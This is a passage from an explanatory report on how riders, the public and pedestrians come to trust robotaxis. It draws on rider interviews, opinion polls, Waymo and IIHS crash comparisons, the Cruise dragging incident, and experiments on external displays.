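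It is much harder to establish whether trust rose to the right level in these studies, because even a regular rider sees too little driving to judge how safe the car is. One of the people Deng and He interviewed had worried about a flat battery or a lost signal, and relaxed over more than 100 rides in which such problems were rare. At the average Waymo trip length in Phoenix, 100 rides come to 460 miles. If a car made a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles, he would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing none in that distance. If it made one every 5,000 miles, the chance would still be about 91 per cent. He can learn a lot from his rides about hard braking and late arrivals, but almost nothing about whether the car is ten times more dangerous than he thinks.

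### What riders do

Behaviour has an advantage over survey answers, because riders bear the consequences. But every act that looks like trust has other possible explanations.

| What a person does | What it may show about trust | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rides again | Earlier rides reassured her | A low fare, or no other way to travel |
| Pays more than a human driver would charge | She thinks the car drives better | Privacy, quiet, or fear of unknown drivers |
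| Sends a child alone | She trusts the car with someone who may not know when to call for help | She trusts unknown drivers even less, or has no time to go along |
| Sleeps | She feels no need to watch the road | She is exhausted, and would sleep in any taxi |
| Leaves the seat belt off | She does not expect a crash | Habit, in a car that does not insist |

The Phoenix trip records show how much the fare can matter to riders. Thirty people took 1,131 Waymo rides in about six months. Use rose sharply in November and December and then fell, although about 17 people kept riding each month. Riders paid three dollars for a trip of any length, while the programme's other taxis charged extra beyond eight miles. They took 187 Waymo trips longer than eight miles, which would have cost an average of $17.50 without the subsidy. A person with little money and limited mobility could reasonably choose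 Waymo at that price with only moderate trust in the car.

Continued use after a price rise is stronger evidence that riders value the service than use while fares are low. Deng and He paid only a few yuan for their early rides in China, but later fares were almost twice the price of an ordinary ride-hailing trip. A woman who had taken 67 rides complained that regular customers no longer got the best discounts, yet she was still riding in October 2025. Low fares alone probably do not explain why she kept riding, but she may have valued something other than the driving.

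Riders may choose a robotaxi for privacy rather than because they trust it. In the 2024 JD Power survey, 77 per cent of riders said they would choose a robotaxi over a human driver for a private conversation if the price were the same, but riders preferred a human driver in an area they did not know well. Some of the Chinese riders talked more freely in a robotaxi, even though they knew it was recording them, because a camera felt less intrusive than a stranger in the front seat.

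Some riders also value being safe from the driver. One woman told Deng and He about loud arguments with tired taxi drivers late at night, which she had found intimidating. Waymo now advertises this benefit, and Chemello (2026), in *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*, describes the November campaign as a bet that women will feel safer in a driverless taxi. A woman who chooses a robotaxi for this reason is weighing the danger from a human driver's behavior against the danger from the car's driving, so her choice can be sensible even if she thinks the car's driving is mediocre.

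Interest in riding and opinion of the robotaxi company can move in opposite directions. During 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo declined while more of them considered using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026).

Riders' behavior during the trip may better reflect their trust in the driving. Before the Phoenix trial, many participants expected to work or read in a self-driving car, but none reported working, studying or sleeping on their most recent Waymo trip. The Federal Transit Administration suggests they were too fascinated by the technology, and the average trip lasted only ten minutes, leaving little time to fall asleep. Some riders stay watchful. A Chinese woman who had taken 20 to 30 rides said she paid more attention to the road than she would with a human driver, although she could do little about what she saw.

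Seat belt use is a poor measure of trust where the car enforces it. One rider said that her robotaxi would not start until she had fastened her belt, which she took as a sign that the service was safe. Deng and He found that another car repeatedly reminded its passenger to fasten her belt but drove off before she had done so.

Trust can also depend on who else is in the car. One man said he would be less likely to choose a robotaxi for a group, because he hardly dared trust it with one life, let alone several. The risk per person is the same, but he would feel responsible for his companions.

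### Screens and explanations

Robotaxi screens show the route and, in some cars, what the car has detected. This information can help a passenger decide whether to call for help, or whether to ride again in the same conditions. One of the Chinese riders trusted the car more after zooming in on the map and finding a red symbol for roadworks. But the symbol, like the pictures on drivers' screens, wasn't evidence of how well the car would drive.

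Some features can raise trust without improving the driving or telling the passenger anything new about it. Deng and He cite a virtual-reality study by Brandt and colleagues in which trust increased as the car's messages went from text to text with speech, and then to a human avatar. In another study they cite, by Gu and colleagues, detailed written explanations kept passengers' sense of safety steady during incidents. That is useful when the car has stopped for a good reason, but it could be over-trust if the car has made a mistake.

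Explanations can also expose the car's mistakes. If a car announces that it is stopping for a cyclist and the passenger can see that there is only a road sign, she learns that the car has made an error, which a vague message would have hidden. *A Transparency Paradox* (2024) studies how specific explanations and errors in the car's perception affect passengers. An operator that wants calm passengers has a reason to prefer vague explanations, but passengers need specific ones to match their trust to the car's performance.

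Riders often learn little from current explanations. One heard the same sentence every time, that the traffic was a bit complex. Another saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know whether to worry. Most interviewees wanted an explanation mainly when something unusual happened, such as hard braking or a long stop, though some also wanted the car to announce lane changes. Timing matters too, because a message can interrupt someone who is reading. *When2Talk* (2026) asked people after each event of an experimental ride whether the vehicle had been right to speak immediately, wait or stay silent. It sensibly measured trust in that decision separately, since a car can time its messages well and still drive badly.

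### When the car stops and does not move

A stalled robotaxi is usually less dangerous than one that makes a mistake at speed, but riders experience stalls far more often than collisions. One man described two stalls to Deng and He. In the first, a bag lay in front of the car, perhaps puffed up by the wind, and the car switched on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road. In the second, his robotaxi met another one at a turn, and neither moved for what he thought was ten or twenty minutes, while the screen kept showing a message that there was a car ahead.

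He kept using robotaxis but said he would avoid them in heavy congestion, where he feared getting stuck, and in areas with many pedestrians. If he learned this from the stalls, his trust became more specific in a useful way. One interview is not enough to establish that he did, and people who gave up on robotaxis after a stall were less likely to be in the sample.

A passenger in the back seat may find it hard to tell whether a robotaxi is waiting out of caution or because something has failed. The car may have detected a child the passenger can't see, or its software may be unable to choose a path. The riders wanted to know what the car had detected and how long they would wait, and one suggested that it should offer a different route. A message about what the car had detected would also help a passenger judge the stop, because she could look out of the window and check.

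Riders can also interpret a decision not to drive in different ways. One rider knew that the services shut down in extreme weather and saw this as giving up whenever conditions became hard. Others found it reassuring that the companies kept to tested routes and expanded gradually. The second view suits a Level 4 car better, since the car is meant to drive only within its operating conditions. If a company kept its cars running in a storm to look capable, it would encourage riders to trust them too much.

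### Help from a person somewhere else

Remote staff may talk to a passenger, advise the software or drive the car themselves. Deng and He encountered remote driving on one of the 22 rides they took for their study. The car was moving abnormally slowly, and the researcher on board panicked and wanted to get out. She found no visible emergency button, but eventually noticed a telephone icon on the screen. Customer service answered, and a remote safety driver took control and stopped the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong, then or afterwards.

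The help worked, but the researcher learned little about how much to trust the next car because she could not tell whether a sensor had failed or the software had been cautious for a good reason. She could have learned the cause from a short message after the ride.

The two researchers then examined the safety equipment more closely. They found a safety video with instructions to press a button to release the door in an emergency, but a sign on the door with instructions to pull the handle twice. The SOS button in Pony.ai's cars was easy to miss above the front passenger seat, and the researchers found no explanation of it in the car. One rider wanted a physical button that would work without a network connection. In the 2024 JD Power survey, a button to reach the local emergency services was among the features people most wanted.

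Passengers also know little about who is watching. One man asked whether staff could see inside any car at any time or only after an incident, and another believed that the cabin camera was for calls and did not record. This confusion could affect safety as well as privacy, because a passenger who assumes that somebody is always watching may not report that the car is driving oddly.

A passenger may also expect too much of the remote operator who answers her call. At 50 km/h a car travels 28 metres in two seconds, so an operator who has just joined the call can free a stuck car but cannot prevent a sudden collision. According to JD Power (2026), the 2026 edition of the rider survey asks how people perceive support from remote operators. Satisfaction questions will not measure whether riders understand what that support can do. Before the car sets off, a service could check this by asking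 passengers to point to the control that would stop the car and say who would respond.

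## Public trust in robotaxis and how it responds to incidents

By February 2026, only 5 per cent of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, and 71 per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable doing so, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Most people's trust in robotaxis therefore has to come from news, advertising, other people's stories and, in a few cities, seeing the cars in traffic.

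### Ten years of AAA surveys

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. Its headline figure is the share who would be afraid to ride in one.

| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | – | – |
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| 2021 | 54% | – | – |
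| 2022 | 55% | – | – |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported the first result. Fortune (2018) reported the next three, Teslarati reported those for 2021 to 2024, and My Central Oregon's *AAA* reported the split for 2025.

Whether public trust rose or fell between April 2018 and January 2025 depends on the measure used. The share of people who were afraid fell by 12 percentage points, but the share who would trust a self-driving car also fell, from 20 to 13 per cent, because many more people said they were unsure.

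Small changes from year to year mean little. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the 2025 survey covered 888 drivers, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 survey was about as large, the drop from 66 per cent that year to 61 per cent in 2025 could be chance. The rise from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023 is too large to be chance.

### Afraid, willing or in favour

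Polls can also ask about things other than fear. Many people are afraid of flying but still believe the statistics on its safety. In May 2026, YouGov asked the same 1,112 Americans several questions, so the differences between the answers cannot come from who took part. The table gives results from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

| Question | Favourable to driverless cars | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
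| Would you feel safe as a passenger in one? | 29% | 61% |
| Would you want to ride in one? | 36%, including 4% who already had | 55% |
| Should your city or town allow driverless taxis? | 31% | 51% |
| Which is safer to ride in now, a driverless car or one driven by an average person? | 7% | 65% |

A newspaper could report any of these rows as the level of public trust. In the last two columns, more than a third of people had ridden in a driverless car or wanted to, but only 7 per cent thought it was the safer choice. Most of the willing riders must therefore have been curious, or have thought the risk small enough to accept.

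Whether people would allow robotaxis on the streets is a separate question from whether they would ride in one, because people who never ride still have to share the street with them. Allowing robotaxis also raises objections unrelated to crashes. In the YouGov survey, 59 per cent named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (hi-tech.ua, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which at least 42 per cent of Americans said they would refuse to use robotaxis even if they were completely safe.

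British answers vary just as much with the question. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 5,168 British adults in January, 20 per cent thought fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads and 62 per cent thought they should not. In the same survey, 23 per cent said they would be willing to be a passenger if the cars were allowed. Three months earlier, YouGov had asked 1,000 people to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a driver, at equal cost and convenience, and only 6 per cent picked the driverless one. In that earlier poll, 12 per cent said they would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi in any conditions. Another 22 per cent would feel comfortable only in good weather, and calibrated trust should depend on conditions in this way.

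Britons may be unusually hard to convince. They were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses were their greatest fear.

### Opinion since 2018

Surveys that repeat the same question are better for judging trends, and none of the American ones shows trust in driverless cars growing. Gallup asked in 2018 and again in October 2025 which mix of vehicles would make roads safest. The share choosing all driverless cars fell from 18 to 13 per cent, while the share expecting such cars to be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 per cent (James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). JD Power's index of comfort with self-driving vehicles, which runs from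 0 to 100, was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026 (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026).

The most careful survey series is AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Each year about 2,000 people watched a video explaining the levels of automation before they answered, and the analysis excluded anyone who still understood little. The survey asked specifically how far drivers would trust each level to make a crash less likely. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 declined over the period, and so did comfort with fully automated robotaxis. Comfort with fully automated trains rose, so a general dislike of automation cannot explain the decline.

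Some survey respondents may have mistaken cars with driver assistance, such as Teslas, for driverless cars. In Gallup's poll, 10 per cent said they had ridden in a driverless car, twice the figure Pew found four months later. Only 58 per cent of JD Power's respondents could correctly identify full automation, up from 43 per cent in 2024.

### What Waymo's safety record measures

Public opinion did not change while evidence about Waymo's safety accumulated. The company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

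Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, counting every crash in which anybody reported an injury, whoever was at fault. It calculates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers, using police records and traffic estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same cities. In calculating the human rate, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. It then raises the rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police.

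Leaving out the last step would change the human rate to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74 per cent, but the conclusion would be the same.

The advantage also differs by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The gap was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, perhaps because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

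A separate comparison published in July, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Robotaxi companies must report even a scratch, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. That removed 78 per cent of the incidents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People often fail to report crashes that they should, so the true human rate is probably higher than the one IIHS used, and the comparison, if anything, understates Waymo's advantage.

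The figures for individual cities seem less precise. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count (Carrier Management (2026)). Waymo itself reported a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city in its analysis. The two studies cover different crashes and periods, so they do not contradict each other, but the exact percentages are a weak guide to how much safer the cars are on a particular street.

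IIHS also depends on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of Waymo's crashes, so its independent analysis uses data that were not independently collected. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo has published earlier versions of its comparison in a peer-reviewed journal and worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on some of the research.

This evidence doesn't show how safe other robotaxis are. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo had published its mileage. A rival's cars may have different sensors, different software and less capable remote staff, and may drive on harder roads. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is a reason for caution. In April 2023 it too published figures showing fewer collisions than human drivers, over its first million driverless miles, but its cars were off the road six months later.

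### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first, then stopped driverless service nationwide. A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that staff had tried to play the whole video in meetings with officials, but that a bad internet connection had sometimes interrupted it and staff had not pointed out what it showed. In November 2024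 the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

AAA's figures show no collapse in public trust after the crash. Fear of autonomous vehicles stood at 68 per cent in early 2023 and 66 per cent in early 2024, and JD Power's index rose slightly. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that AAA attributed the distrust partly to "several well-publicized incidents", but this crash could not have caused the large jump in fear, which came before it.

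Public opinion moved most clearly after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. The share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent to 73 per cent within four months, and AAA did the second survey only weeks after the death. A Tesla driver using Autopilot also died in those weeks, so the Uber crash may not explain the whole rise. The survey after Cruise's crash came about three months later and could have missed a short-lived dip in trust. The effect may also have been small because fear was already high and most Americans lived nowhere near a Cruise car.

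People also kept using robotaxis. Waymo was giving about 10,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2023 and more than 100,000 by August 2024. Those numbers reflect the size of the fleet more than trust, but they would be hard to explain if the public had turned against the technology.

Cruise's concealment should arguably have damaged public trust more than the crash. The driving fault was limited to one company's software and could be fixed. But the public learns about robotaxi safety mostly from operators' reports, and Cruise had shown that an operator might leave out the worst part of an incident.

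### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. With the traffic lights out, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions around the city, and some blocked traffic. The company suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm what the sensors detect. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Human drivers also handle dark signals badly, but they do not depend on a shared remote staff.

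Crash rates don't measure this kind of failure, because a stopped car can block an ambulance without hitting anyone. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today (2026) points out that such events rarely appear in the data the company has to report.

No national poll was taken close enough to the power cut to isolate its effect. JD Power's index was the same in April 2026 as two years earlier. There was also no visible loss of riders. By the spring, Waymo was giving nearly half a million paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs.

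### The freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, as Fortune reported that month. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still running on city streets.

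Waymo's safety figures could not have settled whether the state was right to bar its cars from freeways, because the human rate used for comparison excludes freeways. Millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed lane at freeway speed. The state withdrew permission for the roads where the cars had failed and kept it for those where they had a long record, which is close to what a person with calibrated trust would do. Pollsters mostly ask about "driverless cars" in general, so respondents cannot say that they trust the cars on some roads but not others. It is too soon to know whether the episode changed anyone's opinion.

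### Why people blame the machine more

In the Cruise robotaxi crash, a human driver hit the pedestrian first and fled, but few people remember that driver. Research suggests that this is typical. In three experiments, De Freitas and colleagues (2025, *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*) gave 5,091 people accounts of crashes in which one vehicle was not at fault. When that vehicle was automated, people paid more attention to it and more readily imagined what it might have done to avoid the crash. They then held its maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position.

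*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed both human drivers and automated vehicles less when the situation was difficult, but still blamed the automated vehicles more.

The pattern has an exception that matters for Level 2 cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The public may therefore judge robotaxis too harshly and be too lenient toward systems that rely on a person to catch their errors.

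People also want the cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

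If injury crashes are a fair proxy for risk, Waymo's own figures imply that its cars are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which would meet the lower threshold. IIHS's figure for all police-reportable crashes implies that they are about three times as safe, which would fall short of it. No vehicle on the road comes close to the higher threshold.

People hold automated cars to extreme safety standards partly because they have a high opinion of their own driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found in three studies with 4,566 participants that this opinion and a general aversion to algorithms left people unwilling to adopt automated cars that fell short of those standards. Suppose a robotaxi crashes half as often as the average driver. A woman who believes she crashes a quarter as often as the average driver will think it doubles her risk. Her reasoning is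 sound, but most people who believe this about themselves are wrong. Her own driving is also the wrong comparison for a taxi ride, because the alternative is a stranger at the wheel.

### The case for caution

The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). He has a point, but remaining wary is not necessarily irrational.

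The evidence on Waymo's safety is new. The company drove almost a fifth of its 271 million miles between April and June 2026, so anyone who formed an opinion in 2024 had far less evidence. All of its published comparisons with human drivers come from five urban areas, none known for snow. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because at the US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three over 271 million miles.

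People also have good reason to judge a machine's mistake differently from a person's. A tired driver's misreading of a road closure is little evidence about other drivers, but when a robotaxi misreads one, every car with the same software may do the same, as several of Waymo's did. People who live far from any service can sensibly answer "not sure" when asked about driverless cars in general, because they would have to average a company with a strong record, a company that filed a false report, and others that publish no mileage.

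In YouGov's American poll, 65 per cent said a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a self-driving car, and only 15 per cent were not sure. Caution can justify being unsure, but it does not justify confidence that the human-driven car is safer, at least when the alternative is one of Waymo's cars.

### Whose trust follows the evidence

Nationally, trust declined gradually or stayed flat while the best safety evidence was appearing. It also hardly reacted to individual failures, with the possible exception of 2018. People who have rarely or never encountered a robotaxi seem to hold a settled opinion about the whole category, and neither good nor bad news about one company changes it much.

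People view robotaxis more favourably where the cars are familiar. In YouGov's poll, 22 per cent of people in the western states were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44 per cent in the north-east. InsideEVs reports that about 30 per cent of parents living in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 per cent in cities without the service. Selection may explain part of both gaps, as it may for riders. People who ride in the cars or see them in traffic observe too little driving to judge how often the cars crash.

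## How pedestrians and other road users judge driverless cars

A pedestrian at the kerb has to decide whether to step in front of a driverless car, usually within a few seconds, while someone answering a poll can say they are not sure about such cars.

### What pedestrians look at before they cross

A pedestrian mainly judges the gap, the time before the next car reaches her. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she needs three seconds to cross a lane 4.2 metres wide. A car travelling at a steady 48 km/h covers 40 metres in that time, so it must be at least that far away when she sets off.

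When a gap in traffic is short, a pedestrian looks for signs that the car is slowing. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) draws on research in which pedestrians were more likely to start crossing when a car stopped well short of the crosswalk, because they took this as a clearer sign that it was giving way. Some pedestrians step back to the kerb if a gap turns out to be too small, and in heavy traffic many cross one lane at a time.

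All these cues remain when nobody is driving, but the driver's face, nods, waves and eye contact are gone. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) found in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* that pedestrians usually can't make eye contact with drivers before they cross, although most people believe that they do. In typical light, more than 90 per cent of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, or see the driver at all from 30 metres. On a street with a 25 mph limit, more than 99 per cent of pedestrians would have started to cross before they could see the driver or tell where the driver was looking.

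According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), a review and study of crossing decisions, pedestrians generally judge a car's movement first and then look for an explicit signal to confirm their impression. In a driverless car, there is no driver's face to check for that signal. This probably matters most when the car is close and barely moving, because pedestrians can then tell little from its speed about what it will do next.

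### Cars that only looked empty

Researchers began to study how people react to driverless cars before they could legally put an empty car on the street. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat. He saw through thin black fabric and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car was a Volkswagen with sensors on its roof and "Stanford Autonomous Car" on its doors. At a campus crosswalk, 49 people encountered the car, and another 18 encountered it at a traffic circle. Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that they could see no driver, and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

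Most people crossed as they would in front of any car. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and briefly moved off again just as pedestrians were about to cross. Those two also looked for a driver, apparently to work out what the car was doing.

Pedestrians also forgave the car when it lurched slightly on a university campus. One said they would have been angry if a human driver had done this, but that the technology was interesting. In the crash experiments, by contrast, people blamed automated cars more than human drivers. The reactions may have differed because the lurch hurt nobody. The campus was also in Silicon Valley, and people who liked the car may have been more willing to stop for an interview.

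*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) used the same trick with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians did change their behaviour around the car. In the largest recent version, *On face value* (2025), Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians at the University of Nottingham in Britain, around a car that had no visible driver and gave way to everyone. Only four crossed behind it, and more than 80 per cent kept a steady pace in front of it. Sixty-three people made hand gestures, mostly to thank the car.

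Neither team found that pedestrians needed to see a driver's face to cross an ordinary campus road. But in both studies a hidden person drove the car and could anticipate when someone was about to step out, as human drivers do. The studies therefore tested how pedestrians respond to a driver's seat that looks empty, which is easier to cope with than unfamiliar driving.

### Lights, words and faces on the car

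Designers have proposed external displays to replace the cues a human driver would give. The message matters as much as the form of the display, which varies widely. Some displays use lamps, text or symbols, and others project an image onto the road or make a sound. The engineering company Semcon designed a car with a smile on its grille, and Jaguar Land Rover designed one with eyes.

| Message | Example | What the pedestrian must still judge |
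|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | A turquoise lamp | Whether it will stop |
| It has detected somebody | Eyes that turn towards the pavement | Whether it has detected her, and whether it will stop |
| It is giving way | A pulsing band of light | Whom it is giving way to, and whether it is really slowing |
| She may cross | A crosswalk projected onto the road | Whether every lane is safe |

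Large and colleagues report a consensus that a car should show its intention and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross. Britain's Highway Code has a similar rule for human drivers, who must not wave or flash their lights to invite people across.

In experiments, external displays on driverless cars usually make people more willing to cross. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), people said what they would do as a driverless car approached. With a display, the share who would cross immediately rose from 0.65 to 8.5 per cent, and the share who would wait for the car to stop before crossing in front of it fell from 41 to 30 per cent. Crossing sooner saves time if the car stops, but researchers must also show people cars that will not stop to find out whether a display makes crossing safer.

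External displays seem to help most when the car's movement is hard to interpret. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites experiments in which the displays made it clearer that a car would give way, particularly at low speed, when a driver's face would have been visible in a conventional car.

On real streets, many people don't use the displays on driverless cars. Of 43 people waiting to cross in Nottingham, 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and ten said it had influenced them. Respondents most often named the car's speed as the most important information, followed by its distance. People looked longer at the most human-looking display, which had eyes and a smile, than at a car with no display (2.9 seconds compared with 1.9). They also took almost a second longer to cross in front of it, which is a drawback if they spend that second standing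 in the road.

In another test with a real vehicle, *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), 92 of 135 pedestrians looked at the vehicle's screen. Those who looked tended to cross in front of the vehicle, and the choice of message made no significant difference. Pedestrians who ignore a display don't benefit from it, but they also can't be misled by a wrong message.

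### When the display is wrong

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, ran what they believed was the first experiment on such mistakes. Eighteen participants each encountered a car 12 times in virtual reality. The car appeared 39 metres away, travelling at 30 km/h, and showed either a green walking figure, meaning it would stop, or a yellow hand, meaning it would not. For nine participants, the display was wrong once, in the ninth encounter. Some of them saw the green figure on a car that drove on, and others saw the hand on a car that stopped.

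Everyone obeyed the display when it was right, and all nine people waited when it was wrong. Those who saw the green figure must have noticed that the car wasn't slowing, while those who saw the hand stayed on the pavement even though the car had stopped. They seem to have followed a sensible rule of crossing only if the display and the car's movement agreed.

Trust in the display, confidence in the car and the feeling of safety all dropped in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Afterwards, 16 of the 18 participants said the car had behaved as they expected, including seven of the nine who had seen the error. Holländer and colleagues see the quick recovery as a basis for over-trust. The experiment is too small to establish much, because only four or five people saw the dangerous kind of error. The statistical comparison between the groups doesn't help either, because it pooled all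 12 trials, over which the group that saw the error reported feeling safer than the other group (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5).

A larger experiment found that people do step out. For *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues used a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds in which people could walk across a virtual one-lane road. In each of 50 trials, a car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h. In most of the trials where the car gave way, a thick band of white light around it pulsed. The researchers told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield.

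For 28 people the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for 25 it came on one second after. By trial 37, everyone had seen 18 correct signals in the main experiment. Then the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, and the car kept going. After 12 more normal trials, six of them with a correct signal, this happened again. The table shows how many people were on the road as the car passed.

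| | Light normally came on before braking | Light normally came on after braking began |
|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 of 28 | 9 of 25 |
| Second false signal | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 |

At that speed the car covered 38 metres in less than three seconds, so even a person who set off at once could barely clear the lane. Some people noticed in time to step back, but others were more than a metre into the road and the virtual car hit them.

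Average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after each false signal. It rose again as soon as the display worked again, although the early-light group still trusted the car less than before and entered the road later. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that this group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. The late-light group had less time to check if they still wanted to benefit from the signal. The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous, so their explanation needs to be tested in another experiment.

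Five people walked out at the second false signal, which is the clearest evidence that some pedestrians keep relying on a display after it has failed. By then they had seen one false signal in 25, far too many to justify crossing on the light alone. But the researchers had told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, and nothing could hurt them. The researchers also excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars showing no light, though including them gave similar results. The experiment therefore shows that a prominent signal can override what people see of a car's movement, but not how often this would happen on a street.

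### Whom the message is for

A car's signal can mislead pedestrians even when it is working properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light up because it is about to stop for somebody further down the road. If two people stand 20 metres apart, both can see the light, and the nearer one may step out in front of the car before it begins to slow for the other.

The Nottingham displays could indicate whether the car was giving way to people on the left, on the right or on both sides, but couldn't distinguish between two people on the same side. Large and colleagues note that critics raise this problem about artificial eyes but seldom about human drivers, who also can't look at two people at once. But a driver can point or wave, and a pedestrian who can't see the driver's eyes knows that she has received no message.

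On multi-lane roads, a crosswalk projected by a robotaxi stopped in the near lane can also lead a pedestrian into the path of a car in the next lane. The pedestrian needs about three seconds to pass the robotaxi. In that time the other car can travel 40 metres, and the robotaxi may hide it from view. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests synchronising the displays of neighbouring automated cars and extending the projection across both lanes. This would work only if the car in the second lane had confirmed that it would stop. If a person were driving that car, the longer projection would indicate a safe crossing that the robotaxi could not guarantee.

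### Marker lamps

A marker lamp is a simpler display that shows only that the automation is driving. SAE International published a voluntary recommended practice for these lamps in 2019 and chose blue-green, a colour that other road users would not confuse with brake lights or indicators. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada would allow turquoise lamps on cars with Drive Pilot. California's permit covered test cars for two years, while Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year.

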